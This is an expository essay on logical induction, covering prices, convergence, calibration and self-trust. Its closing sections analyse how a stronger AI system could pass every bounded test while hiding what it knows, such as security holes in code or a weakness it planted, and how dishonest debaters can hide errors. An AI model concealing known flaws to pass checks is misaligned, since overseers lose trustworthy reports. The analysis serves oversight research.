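No new information about φ appeared during these three days. The price rose by 20 cents only because B could no longer afford to bet against A. B stays out even if the deductive process refutes φ on day 4, which would show that B was right. The firm runs every trader on every budget because a version of B with a larger budget could have kept trading until the refutation arrived.

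### Where the knowledge comes from

The market maker ignores what sentences mean. It prices any sentence that no order mentions at zero, so "1 + 1 = 2" and its negation both start at zero and stay there until some trader bets on one of them. Early prices also depend on the arbitrary order in which traders are listed. If A and B placed orders too small for their budgets to matter, the firm would give the first trader a total weight of 1/2 and the second 1/4. The price would be about 77 cents if A were listed first and about 63 cents if B were.

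Proofs affect the market maker only through the budgeter, which uses the sentences the deductive process has released to decide which worlds are still plausible. Suppose the deductive process releases φ on day 4 of the example. A paid $2.75 for 3.75 shares, so it is now $1 ahead in every plausible world. But the price stays at 90 cents, because A will not pay more and nobody else is trading.

The price can reach $1 only if some trader buys φ above 90 cents. Suppose a third trader joins on day 4 and buys one share of φ every day at any price. The orders now cancel at 98 cents. At that price, A sells the third trader one share a day and loses 2 cents on each. A can lose $11, its $10 budget plus its $1 profit, so the price stays at 98 cents for 550 days. Once A runs out of money, the price rises to $1.

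The full algorithm's list of traders includes one for every pattern that a polynomial-time program can bet on, including the pattern that proven sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the sentences could be numbered, so the algorithm would receive only a stream of facts such as "#8517 is false". The algorithm develops accurate beliefs about arithmetic if these facts come from a program that proves theorems of arithmetic, and about set theory if the program proves theorems of set theory.

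The paper compares this with Ray Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference from the 1960s, an idealised method that predicts a sequence by weighting every computable hypothesis about it by simplicity. In Solomonoff's method, and in many practical methods that combine the advice of several experts, each expert makes its own predictions. A trader in logical induction can be much more limited. For example, the trader that profits from price gaps between φ and ¬¬φ doesn't have to predict whether φ is true. The prices available to each trader already reflect all the others' orders, and it has to correct only one kind of mistake.

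Only the traders' orders move the prices, so the choice of traders determines which patterns the market is sure to learn. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the same construction would work for sentences that are not about logic. In one of their examples, the sentences describe the bits of a webcam image, and the market learns to predict what the camera will show.

*Bounded oracle induction* also changes the rules for submitting orders. It rebuilds the algorithm around a bounded form of a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Reflective oracles rely on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalises Brouwer's. In the rebuilt version, the program that writes a trading formula and the formula itself are no longer distinct.

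### Running time

The 2016 paper gives no running time for the algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definitions to make the proofs clear rather than the program fast. The running time depends heavily on the order in which the program lists the traders and the rational prices, and the paper doesn't specify that order.

The search for prices alone takes an enormous amount of computation. If one day's orders mention only 20 sentences and prices in whole cents are precise enough, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible lists of prices, and checking a single list can require valuing the firm's order in about a million worlds. Arbital's commentary mentions, without giving a source, that the running time might be reduced to something like 2^(2ⁿ). Even that would grow from about 10⁷⁷ steps at n = 8 to about 10¹⁵⁴ at n = 9.

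Before it can search for prices that defeat the traders' combined strategy, the algorithm has to run every trader that has joined the firm. It therefore always does more computing than any one of the traders it prevents from exploiting its prices. A market built this way is a stronger reasoner than its individual traders, but it gets that strength from this extra computing.

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They hope the algorithm will play the same role as Solomonoff's method, which nobody can run but which has influenced practical ways of combining predictions. Besides being slow, the algorithm has no way to concentrate on a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and spends its time on whatever sentences the listed traders bet on. A checker who needs an answer about one particular piece of code would have to wait for the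 algorithm to reach it.

A faster program would probably need more days for its prices to settle, but the paper leaves the exact trade-off as an open problem. It does prove that, for any logical inductor over a theory such as Peano arithmetic, no computable function can give, for every theorem and margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1.

The proof shows that such a function would let a program decide whether any given sentence φ is provable, which is known to be impossible. The program would run two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and the other for a margin and a day at which the price of φ is further from $1 than the function allows for a theorem. If φ is provable, only the first search succeeds. If φ is not provable, a logical inductor's price for it settles strictly below $1, so the second search succeeds.

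## What the prices are guaranteed to get right, and how soon

Garrabrant and colleagues prove dozens of theorems about logical inductors, mostly by the same kind of argument. They suppose the prices lack some good property and describe an efficiently computable trader that could exploit them. The criterion rules out such a trader, so every logical inductor must have the property, whatever program computes its prices. The theorems assume that the deductive process gradually releases everything provable in some consistent theory.

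### Prices that settle and fit together

The convergence theorem states that for every sentence φ, the limit

P∞(φ) = lim Pₙ(φ) as n → ∞

exists. Every price eventually stops moving by any noticeable amount, even if no proof ever decides the sentence.

Suppose instead that the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could buy a share whenever the price fell below 40 cents and sell it once the price rose above 60, gaining at least 20 cents per swing with less than 40 cents at risk. Its program would need only those two prices, not a forecast of the swings, and the efficiently computable traders include a program for every such pair.

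In the full proof, the trader's orders vary smoothly with the price, and it keeps track of its holdings so that it never owns more than one share. Without that limit, a trader that bought a share every day the price was low might buy 10 shares before the first high price, 100 before the second and 1,000 before the third. It would profit on each batch, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

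The limiting prices are also coherent, which means that P∞ defines a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the theory. Gaifman showed in 1964 that this follows from three conditions:

- If the theory proves φ, then P∞(φ) = 1.
- If the theory refutes φ, then P∞(φ) = 0.
- If the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

If the price of a theorem settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then gain 5 cents a day by buying a share every day. If a refuted sentence settled at 5 cents, selling a share every day would earn the same. For the third condition, suppose φ settles at 30 cents, ψ at 40 and "φ or ψ" at 60. Once the deductive process has ruled out φ and ψ both being true, a trader can buy a share of "φ or ψ" for 60 cents every day and sell one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 70. The payoffs cancel in every plausible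 world, so the trader gains 10 cents a day.

Coherence in the limit is not much use to a checker by itself, and an algorithm that Demski published in 2012 already had it. A program that priced every sentence at $0 until its proof was found, and at $1 afterwards, would eventually price every theorem correctly, but never before finding the proof.

### Theorems before their proofs

Logical inductors do get ahead of the proofs. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a sequence of theorems that some program can list efficiently, writing down φₙ in time polynomial in n. The theorem that the paper calls provability induction states that

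Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

For an efficiently listed sequence of refutable sentences, the prices go to 0 in the same way.

The sentences must be easy to write down, but they can be arbitrarily hard to prove. The paper's example is a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the theory cannot prove this in general. For each input n, the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" can be proved by running the program. If the run on input n finishes only on day 10ⁿ, the hundredth sentence has no proof until day 10¹⁰⁰. But from some point in the sequence onwards, the market prices the nth sentence close to $1 by day n.

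If the prices failed to do this, a trader could profit by buying a share of φₙ when it costs less than, say, 95 cents, waiting for the proof, and then repeating this with the next underpriced sentence. It would never have more than 95 cents at risk and would gain at least 5 cents each time. Its profits might come 10¹⁰⁰ days apart, but the criterion sets no deadline for profits, so the trader would still exploit the market. The theorem can cover such difficult sentences only because the trader may wait this long, which is also why it gives no date by which the prices must be accurate.

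Garrabrant and colleagues compare the situation to that of the mathematicians Ramanujan and Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas without proofs, and Hardy checked them slowly. After enough of them had turned out to be correct, Hardy had reason to believe the next one before he could prove it. The market can likewise rely on a track record without any insight into why the sentences are true.

The pace of one sentence a day is arbitrary. The even-numbered sentences of an efficient list form an efficient list, as do the odd-numbered ones, so the market eventually prices two new sentences a day correctly, or n² of them by day n. Its prices also come to reflect relations between sentences whose truth can't yet be predicted. In the example of the slow program, the prices of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" on the nth input come to add up to about $1 by day n. Otherwise a trader could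 profit by buying or selling one share of each and waiting for the run to finish.

### Calibration and feedback

Provability induction covers sequences in which every sentence is true. For sequences that mix true and false sentences, the paper measures the average error of the prices. Let Thm(φ) be 1 if the theory proves φ and 0 if it refutes φ, and take an efficiently listed sequence in which it always does one or the other. The average error up to day n is

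Bₙ = Σ wᵢ·(Pᵢ(φᵢ) − Thm(φᵢ)) / Σ wᵢ,

where both sums run from i = 1 to n. The weights wᵢ, between 0 and 1, select which prices to test. Their total must be infinite, and a formula of the kind that traders use must compute them from the prices so far. If every weight is 1, Bₙ is the average price minus the fraction of sentences that are true.

For every such choice of weights, Bₙ comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, and if it converges, it converges to zero. Calibration is the special case in which only sentences priced between, say, 79 and 81 cents get any weight. If the market keeps producing such prices and the fraction of these sentences that are true converges, its limit is between 79% and 81%. The general theorem also rules out the cheating forecaster described earlier, which gives 80% to sentences it knows to be true, provided that an efficient rule can pick those sentences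 out.

Suppose sentences priced at 80 cents turned out true only 60% of the time. A trader that sold them would gain 20 cents a share on average. To limit its risk, it could sell tiny fractions of shares over a long run of sentences, wait until the deductive process had settled them all, and then start a longer run with smaller fractions. This works if the error is about the same over every long run. If the fraction of true sentences keeps swinging, as in the blocks of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sentences described earlier, a run may end without a profit. The theorem then guarantees only that the average error returns to near zero infinitely often, and it may be large in between.

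Prompt answers remove this exception. Suppose the tests fall only on days f(1), f(2), f(3), … and that a program can work out whether the sentence for day f(n) is true in time at most proportional to f(n+1). (The function f must be strictly increasing, with f(n) greater than n, and computable in time polynomial in f(n).) Then

Bₙ → 0 as n → ∞,

even if the fraction of true sentences never settles. With f(n) = 10ⁿ, for example, the tests fall on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Deciding the sentence for day 100 may take at most some fixed multiple of 1,000 steps, so the answer is available around the time of the next test.

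A trader that knows the earlier answers can adjust each bet to what it has won so far. Suppose Bₙ exceeds 0.1 infinitely often, meaning that on those days the prices tested so far have been at least 10 cents too high on average. A trader starts with $1. At each test, for every dollar it currently has, it sells 0.05·wᵢ shares. Writing xᵢ for wᵢ·(Pᵢ(φᵢ) − Thm(φᵢ)), its wealth after n tests is the product of the factors 1 + 0.05·xᵢ, which is at least

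exp(0.05·Σxᵢ − 0.0025·Σwᵢ).

Whenever Bₙ exceeds 0.1, the first sum is more than a tenth of the second, so the trader has at least exp(0.0025·Σwᵢ) dollars. This lower bound is about $22,000 once the weights add up to 4,000, and it grows without limit. The trader can never lose more than the dollar it started with, so it exploits the market. Without prompt answers, it could not calculate its wealth or how much it could afford to bet.

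This is the guarantee that best fits a checker who asks a question, learns the truth and then asks another. But it only covers averages, so individual prices can still be far too high or far too low if no efficient rule can tell which are which. It also doesn't cover questions the checker can't settle in time, which are the ones where a stronger reasoner would be most useful.

### Digits that look random

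Some sequences have no pattern that a bounded trader can find. The paper calls a sequence of decidable sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every choice of weights of the kind just described, the weighted fraction of true sentences converges to p. No efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can then pick out an infinite subset in which the sentences are true more often or less often than p. For an efficiently listed sequence of this kind,

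Pₙ(φₙ) → p as n → ∞.

The paper's formal example of a price approaching a probability uses sentences saying that a particular digit of π is a 7. The digits' positions are given by the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any function built from ordinary repeated exponentiation. In its usual version, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is a tower of seven 2s, minus 3. Each sentence is short, but nobody could compute the digit by the day in question. If no efficient method predicts these digits, as the paper assumes without proof, the prices approach 10 cents. The usual illustration gives the same price for "the nth digit of π is a 7" when n is large, but a program can compute that digit in time polynomial in n. A trader could therefore know it on day n, and the price would have to approach 0 or $1.

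If the market kept pricing these sentences at 5 cents, a trader could buy shares in them and gain about 5 cents a share on average, because about one share in ten would pay $1. The trader would hold at most one unsettled share at a time, and each day it would take a limited number of steps to check whether the deductive process had settled its earlier bets. It might detect a settlement long after it happened, but this would only delay the next purchase.

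A stronger version of the theorem covers the blocks of sentences that depend on remote digits of π. It requires the frequency to settle only on subsets sparse enough that the deductive process can decide each sentence before the next one comes up. If the digits are unpredictable, the market eventually prices each sentence in the blocks at about 50 cents.

The weights may depend on the market's own prices, which matters when the reasoner behind the market knows more than the traders. If the reasoner has computed the digits and sets its prices to match, anyone can read the digits off the prices, so the sequence is predictable and the theorem no longer applies. A reasoner that posts 10 cents whatever the digit is, like the one described earlier that concealed a digit, keeps the sequence pseudorandom to the traders, and the theorem then requires exactly that price.

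### Sentences that no proof decides

Some sentences are neither provable nor refutable in the theory. The non-dogmatism theorem keeps their limiting prices away from the extremes:

- If the theory does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1.
- If the theory does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) > 0.

Suppose the price of φ sank towards zero although the theory never refuted φ. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. Together these purchases cost less than $1. But the number of shares grows without limit, and there is always a plausible world in which φ is true and each share pays $1. The trader would exploit the market, so the price cannot go to zero. A similar trader that sells shares keeps the price from going to $1.

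The paper also bounds how extreme the limiting price can be. If the theory does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) is at least C·2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ and C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on φ. The guaranteed minimum is therefore higher for simple sentences than for complicated ones. A related theorem shows that a logical inductor can give a positive limiting probability to an entire infinite list of axioms, such as those of standard set theory. It does so whenever a program can enumerate the axioms and they are consistent with the theory. If the market treated each axiom as a separate coin toss, the probability that all of them were true would be zero.

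Garrabrant and colleagues point out in their shorter paper that non-dogmatic beliefs are easy to revise. A reasoner that gives an undecided sentence a positive probability can later suppose it is true and work out sensible probabilities for everything else. If it had given the sentence probability zero, the usual rule for conditional probability would require dividing by zero.

### No dates and no single answers

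These theorems all describe what happens as n goes to infinity. If Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, then for every margin of error there is a day N after which the prices stay within that margin of 1. Garrabrant and colleagues put no limit on N, so the theorems allow the prices to be nonsense for any finite number of days.

The theorems also don't guarantee anything about the price of a particular sentence on a particular day. For example, the sentence "this program outputs 17 on input 32" belongs to many efficient lists, such as "the program outputs 17 on input n" and "the program outputs n on input 32", and the prices in each list eventually fit any efficient pattern in it. But each theorem allows any finite number of errors, and the price of the sentence that the checker cares about may be one of them.

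If the theory decides the sentence, its price will converge to $0 or $1. But the deductive process will also prove or disprove the sentence by some finite day, and no theorem guarantees that the price is accurate before then. Someone checking one important question about one piece of code therefore gets no more assurance from these theorems than from waiting for the proof.

### The limiting prices fail the criterion

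One might expect the limiting prices P∞ to be the best a logical inductor could post, since they are coherent and non-dogmatic and already give every theorem a price of $1. Alex Appel showed that a market posting P∞ every day would not satisfy the logical induction criterion. (No program can compute these prices in general, but the definition of exploitation still applies to them.)

The proof uses sentences about an infinite string of bits that the theory does not constrain. For each m, the string has 2ᵐ possible beginnings, exactly one of which is right. The prices of the sentences describing them add up to $1, so at least one sentence costs no more than 1/2ᵐ dollars. Each day, a trader sells whatever it holds and spends $1 on the next sentence in a list covering every m. The prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back and never has more than $1 at risk. When it reaches the cheapest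 sentence for m = 20, it buys at least 1,048,576 shares, each of which pays $1 in some plausible world. Since m can be arbitrarily large, the trader's plausible gains have no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

This happens even in a single world, one where each bit of the string is the cheaper of the two continuations, so that the price of the string so far at least halves with every bit. There, the trader's net worth is −$1 on most days and occasionally jumps to an enormous sum. In an ordinary logical inductor the prices keep moving, so the trader may have to sell for less than it paid, and its losses can add up.

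Appel took the result as a sign that the criterion is too strict and suggested two ways to relax it. One was to disregard profits that occur only in a set of worlds with probability zero. The other was to require a trader's net worth to grow towards infinity, not just jump up now and then. A commenter sketched an argument that the second change would not help. A trader could build a list of sentences such that the first n have probability at most 1/2ⁿ of all being true, and for each n spend 1/2ⁿ dollars on the conjunction of the first n. It would spend at most $1 in total and get at least one share for each n. In a world where all the sentences are true, its net worth would grow towards infinity.

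In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat and a collaborator found a weaker criterion that constant prices can satisfy. The collaborator recalled that it changes little in practice, because any method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process, as the 2016 algorithm does, also meets the original one. The collaborator found Appel's result puzzling but not damaging, since logical inductors come to trust their later prices over their current ones.

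This result gives a checker another reason not to treat failure of the criterion as proof of bad beliefs. The all-knowing reasoner described earlier failed because it was certain of sentences before their proofs arrived, but the limiting prices can fail even on sentences that will never be proved or disproved, where the prices are strictly between 0 and 1.

### A market with a finite bound

In a simpler kind of market, we can say how many questions it takes for a good trader to prevail. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) studied traders who follow John Kelly's rule of betting to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. The traders bet on one question at a time, and each question is settled before they bet on the next.

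Suppose a share in "yes" costs π and a share in "no" costs 1 − π. A Kelly bettor who gives "yes" probability p does best by spending a fraction p of its wealth on "yes" and the rest on "no", by the same calculation that makes the logarithmic scoring rule proper. Its wealth is multiplied by p/π if the answer is yes and by (1 − p)/(1 − π) if the answer is no. Because the traders' total wealth stays the same, π must be the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth. Wealth therefore moves to the traders who gave the right answers higher probabilities, in the proportions that Bayes' theorem gives.

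The log loss on a question is −ln of the probability given to the answer that proves right. Multiplying the factors over many questions gives

final share of wealth = initial share · exp(market's total log loss − trader's total log loss).

Nobody's share can exceed 1, so

market's total log loss ≤ trader's total log loss + ln(1/initial share).

The inequality holds for every trader, after any number of questions and whatever the answers are.

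Suppose a trader starts with 2⁻²⁰ of all the wealth, about a millionth. It gives the right answer to every question a probability of 0.9, while the other traders give it 0.5. Each question multiplies the trader's wealth relative to everyone else's by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The trader has as much wealth as the rest of the market combined once 1.8ⁿ reaches about 2²⁰, where n is the number of questions. This takes 20·ln(2)/ln(1.8) ≈ 23.6 questions, which rounds up to 24.

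| Questions settled | Trader's share of the wealth | Price of the next right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | $0.50 |
| 10 | 0.03% | $0.50 |
| 20 | 10.8% | $0.54 |
| 23 | 41.5% | $0.67 |
| 24 | 56.1% | $0.72 |
| 30 | 97.7% | $0.89 |

The price barely moves over the first ten questions, and most of the change comes between the twentieth and the thirtieth. The market's total log loss never exceeds the trader's by more than 20·ln(2) ≈ 13.9. Over 1,000 questions, the excess averages at most 0.014 per question.

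This bound holds for markets of Kelly bettors but not for logical inductors, and the logical induction criterion has no counterpart to it. The 2016 paper's algorithm does limit each trader's gains, but far more loosely. For a trader with weight 2⁻²⁰ in the trading firm, the limit is about $3.1 million. If that trader bought one share a day at 50 cents and was always right, the mispricing could last about 6.3 million days before the trader reached the limit. A trader that reinvested its winnings would reach its own limit much sooner, but it would have a different place in the list and a different weight.

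The better bound for Kelly markets requires someone to settle every question truthfully before the next one, whereas logical induction also constrains the prices of sentences that never settle. The bound is also useful only if some trader in the market predicts well, and the market has to run every trader to find its price. Traders grow rich by being accurate, whatever their motives, so a trader that was accurate only in order to abuse its influence later would grow just as rich. Finally, the bound limits only the total loss, so the market could incur nearly all of the 13.9 on one question by pricing the right answer at about one in a million.

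## From unexploitable prices to trust in a stronger reasoner

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor comes to defer to its own later prices, meaning that if it learned a later price, it would adopt that price as its own probability. The later prices are better informed because the inductor has seen more proofs and run more traders by day 1,000 than by day 10. A checker would like to defer to a stronger reasoner in the same way, but the proof depends on the stronger reasoner being the same inductor at a later time.

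### Deferring to one's own later prices

Ordinary probability theory already requires people to trust their later beliefs. If a detective is sure that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer, she should be convinced today. If she expects the evidence to move her probability to 90% or 30%, with equal chances, her probability today should be 60%.

Logical inductors obey a similar rule, although their beliefs also change through further computation. Let f(n) be some day after day n, and let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be an efficiently listed sequence of sentences. Then

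Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ)) → 0 as n → ∞.

Here Eₙ(X) is the market's expectation on day n of a quantity X between 0 and 1, calculated as the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", …, "X > (n−1)/n". If prices on day 10 give probability 1 to X being 0.65, seven of the ten sentences cost $1 and three cost nothing, so the expectation is 0.7. In the rule above, X is the later price of φₙ, which can only be estimated on day n. If φₙ cost 40 cents and its expected later price was 60 cents, a trader could buy shares now and sell them on day f(n).

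The self-trust theorem adds a condition. Roughly,

Eₙ(φₙ | P_f(n)(φₙ) > p) ≳ p.

The market today gives φₙ a probability of at least p conditional on its later price being above p, apart from an error that vanishes as n grows. For example, an inductor that currently gives φₙ a low probability will still give it at least about 95% conditional on its later price exceeding 95 cents.

The exact theorem uses a gradual cut-off. Let I be 0 if the later price is at most p, 1 if it exceeds p by some small margin, and in between otherwise. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

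Eₙ(1(φₙ)·I) ≳ p·Eₙ(I).

If p is 0.95 and the market's expected value of I is 0.1, the market's price for a bet that pays I dollars if φₙ is true must be at least 9.5 cents.

With a sharp cut-off, the theorem would be false. Take a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day f(n) is below 50 cents. If that price will be 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so today's probability for it, conditional on such a price, should be close to zero, and deferring to the later price would be a mistake. The gradual cut-off avoids the problem because the condition reveals only that the later price will be very close to 50 cents, not which side of 50 it will fall on, so the inductor assigns the sentence a probability of roughly 50%.

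### Experts who doubt themselves

Philosophers have looked for a general rule of deference. *Deference Done Right* lists a person's own future degrees of belief among the experts they might defer to, along with objective chances and highly rational people. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, from the 1980s, requires a person who learns that their later probability for φ will be p to assign φ a probability of exactly p now. The self-referential sentence above is a counterexample to this principle for logical inductors.

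Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, point out a wider problem. Many experts are modest, meaning that they are not certain that they deserve deference. Suppose R is a complete set of probabilities that the expert might hold. A principle in the style of reflection requires

P(φ | the expert's probabilities are R) = R(φ).

Now let φ be the sentence "the expert's probabilities are R". The left side is 1, so R must give this sentence probability 1. An expert who is at all unsure of her own probabilities cannot satisfy the principle.

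A variant called New Reflection replaces the right side with R(φ | the expert's probabilities are R). This removes the contradiction but permits absurd deference. A forecaster might give rain a probability of 10% whenever it is going to rain and 90% whenever it isn't, and know this about herself without knowing which probability she currently has. Given that her probability is 10%, she is certain of rain, and so is anyone else who knows her habits. New Reflection therefore holds, even though her forecasts always favor the wrong outcome.

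*Deference done better* proposes that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision using their opinions instead of one's own. Under the corresponding one-sided principle, someone who learns that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least t must also have an estimate of at least t. Dorst and colleagues show that this is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own.

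The self-trust theorem has the same one-sided form, except that its cut-off is gradual and it allows an error that shrinks to zero. Logical inductors therefore defer to their later selves in much the way Dorst and colleagues recommend, but only in the long run.

The theorem covers prices on any computable later day, but not the limiting price P∞(φ), which no program can compute in general. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether some inductor over Peano arithmetic could also match its prices to its expectations of their limits, with arithmetic proving that those limits exist. The obvious construction sets every price to zero forever if a contradiction in arithmetic is ever found. Arithmetic can prove that these prices have limits, but it can't prove its own consistency, so the market keeps some probability on a contradiction. It therefore prices an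 obvious truth at nearly $1, while its expectation of the limiting price is noticeably lower. A commenter proposed a different construction but then withdrew a key step of the argument.

### Why trust in oneself does not extend to others

A logical inductor's later prices can be, in an exact sense, those of a much stronger reasoner. Suppose we keep only an ordinary logical inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day kept is 2^(2ⁿ). This thinned sequence is a logical inductor even against exponential-time traders, which can run for up to about 2^(nᶜ) steps on day n for a constant c, relative to a deductive process thinned in the same way. By day 2^(2ⁿ), a polynomial-time trader has more steps available than an exponential-time trader needs for n. If an exponential-time trader could exploit the thinned sequence, a polynomial-time trader could therefore copy it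 and exploit the original inductor, which is impossible because no polynomial-time trader can exploit a logical inductor.

The self-trust theorem also applies to these days, so on day n an inductor defers to the price of a reasoner that far more powerful traders cannot exploit.

The inductor's deference to its later prices depends on three features that another agent lacks. The later prices are set in the same market, so a trader who buys today can sell at them. They come from a process that meets the logical induction criterion over the same proofs. The theory can also represent the inductor's program, so the deductive process eventually proves what each price was. If the stronger reasoner is a separate AI system, nobody can sell shares at the probabilities it reports unless someone sets up a market for that, and its reports need not meet any criterion.

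A logical inductor can still learn to rely on another agent. If the deductive process releases the agent's reports along with the correct answers, a trader that bets in line with accurate reports will profit, and prices will come to follow those reports. This reliance is based on the agent's track record on settled questions. The self-trust theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will be as accurate on questions nobody can settle, or rule out that it will answer those differently.

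### Two jobs for the stronger reasoner

A stronger reasoner can either set a market's prices or trade in the market. In logical induction, it sets the prices, and weaker traders test them by betting against them. The algorithm does more computing than any trader it must prevent from exploiting its prices. In Hanson's market maker and the market of Kelly bettors, the stronger reasoner can be one trader among many, whose bets move prices that someone else's mechanism computes.

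Suppose an AI system sets the prices, posting a probability for each of many claims about a large program. Smaller AI systems and people with testing tools bet against it, and none of them makes a steady profit. The argument that the checker should therefore trust the prices has four premises:

1. Some bounded trader can find any error that matters.
2. Someone settles the bets correctly.
3. Traders bet on what they find.
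4. Corrections arrive before anyone relies on the prices.

Settling bets correctly is hard when nobody can check the truth. Traders may withhold what they find if that serves their aims. And the theorems about logical inductors don't limit how long an error can last. But even if every bet is settled correctly, traders are eager to share what they find, and time is unlimited, bounded traders can still miss errors that matter.

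### A known digit priced at 10 cents

This can happen with the reasoner described earlier, which knows a remote digit of π but posts 10 cents for a 7 whatever the digit is. Even perfect settlement doesn't help bounded traders exploit it, because learning one digit doesn't help them predict the next.

The case does not depend on anything special about π. A reasoner could run the 2016 algorithm, post the prices it computes, and keep everything else it knows to itself. The proof that no bounded trader exploits those prices holds whatever else the reasoner knows. Meeting the logical induction criterion therefore can't show that the reasoner has disclosed its beliefs.

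Revealing part of what it knows is riskier for the reasoner than revealing nothing. Suppose it posts a price of 12 cents when the digit is a 7 and 9 cents when it isn't. A trader can notice the pattern after a few settlements, then buy at 12 cents and gain 88 cents a share.

The same thing happens when someone averages two logical inductors of different strengths. Suppose the weaker one prices a sequence of sentences, each of which is true if and only if the weaker inductor prices it below 50 cents on a given day. Its prices approach 50 cents. A stronger inductor, built to withstand traders who have time to compute the weaker one's prices, prices the same sentences near $1 or near zero, whichever is right. Both inductors meet the criterion, but their average does not. It is about 75 cents for the true sentences and 25 cents for the false ones, so a trader that buys at 75 and sells at 25 gains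 about 25 cents each time. Weak traders can thus force a reasoner to reveal everything it knows if its prices already reveal some of it, but not if they reveal none.

A price of 10 cents on a digit of π is harmless. But suppose a program has 1,000 functions, ten of which contain a security hole that the checker's tools can't detect. An AI system that knows which ten could post a 1% probability of a hole for every function. These prices are perfectly calibrated, and traders limited to the checker's tools can't beat them. But the checker needs to know which functions have holes, and the prices don't show that.

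If the reasoner is a trader, it forgoes profit by staying silent. In a Hanson market with b = 100 and a price of 10 cents, a trader who knows the digit is a 7 earns 100·ln(0.99/0.1) ≈ $229 by moving the price to 99 cents. A trader who knows it isn't a 7 earns about $9.50 by moving the price to 1 cent. A proper scoring rule gives a lone price-setter the same kind of incentive once the answer is known. The logical induction criterion gives no such incentive, because it penalises only errors that a bounded trader can turn into profit.

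### Predictions that no efficient test can tell from reality

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, used ideas from cryptography to define what it means for predictions to pass every test in some class. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) sets out the basic version, in which a test program receives a randomly drawn case x and an outcome. The outcome is drawn using either the true probability p*(x) or the predicted probability p(x). The predictions are outcome indistinguishable if every test program in the class accepts both kinds of pair equally often, to within ε.

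For the digits of π, p*(x) is 1 if the digit at position x is a 7 and 0 if it isn't, while p(x) is always 0.1. A test program receives a position together with "7" or "not 7", and has to determine whether this label came from the real digit or from a random draw with a 10% chance of "7". A program that can't compute or predict the digit can't tell which.

These tests are closely related to bets. Let d(x, 1) and d(x, 0) be the probabilities that a test program accepts case x with the outcomes "yes" and "no". The difference between how often it accepts real outcomes and how often it accepts simulated ones is

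E[(p*(x) − p(x))·(d(x, 1) − d(x, 0))].

This is also the expected profit of a trader who buys d(x, 1) − d(x, 0) shares in "yes" at price p(x). The predictions therefore pass exactly when no trader built from a test program has an expected gain or loss of more than ε per question.

Unlike the logical induction criterion, this definition has an explicit margin. But it applies only to questions drawn from a fixed distribution, and it allows a trader to gain ε/2 on every question forever. Dwork and colleagues also define stricter versions in which the tests can inspect the predictor, somewhat as traders in logical induction can see the prices.

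A reasoner that hides a digit it knows can pass such a test as easily as one that doesn't know the digit. Indistinguishability compares the predictions with what the tests can compute, so it can't show how much more the predictor knew.

### Rivals of equal strength

A natural remedy is to let equally strong reasoners bet against each other. If a second system has also computed the digit, it can buy at 10 cents and correct the price even if the first system stays silent.

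If the two systems disagree, they can help a weak referee settle the bet. Using a method for checking outsourced computations, the referee asks both systems for a record of the calculation, compares the records at the halfway point, and then repeats the process within the half where they first differ. For a calculation of 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, 40 comparisons isolate a single disputed step, which the referee can check by hand. The correct answer wins as long as one of the two systems did the calculation honestly.

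But equal computing power does not guarantee equal knowledge. Suppose a reasoner secretly chooses two large prime numbers and publishes their product. It knows the last digit of the smaller prime, which must be 1, 3, 7 or 9. A rival with the same computing power has no known practical way to recover the primes, and would think 25 cents a fair price for each possibility. The first reasoner can post 25 cents for all four, even though it knows the answer, and the rival would see no profitable trade. An AI system that wrote a program and hid a weakness in it could have a similar advantage over an equally capable reviewer.

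Competition therefore brings out knowledge that at least two reasoners have, provided they actually compete. If only one reasoner knows something, competition can't bring it out unless that reasoner is willing to trade on it.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Reasoners may also know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. This problem appeared in work on AI debate, a 2018 proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. The debaters break the question into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that the judge can decide. Researchers hoped that an honest debater could always steer the debate towards the faulty step in a dishonest argument.

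In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on people debating physics questions, such as problems about icebergs and a ball on a string. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

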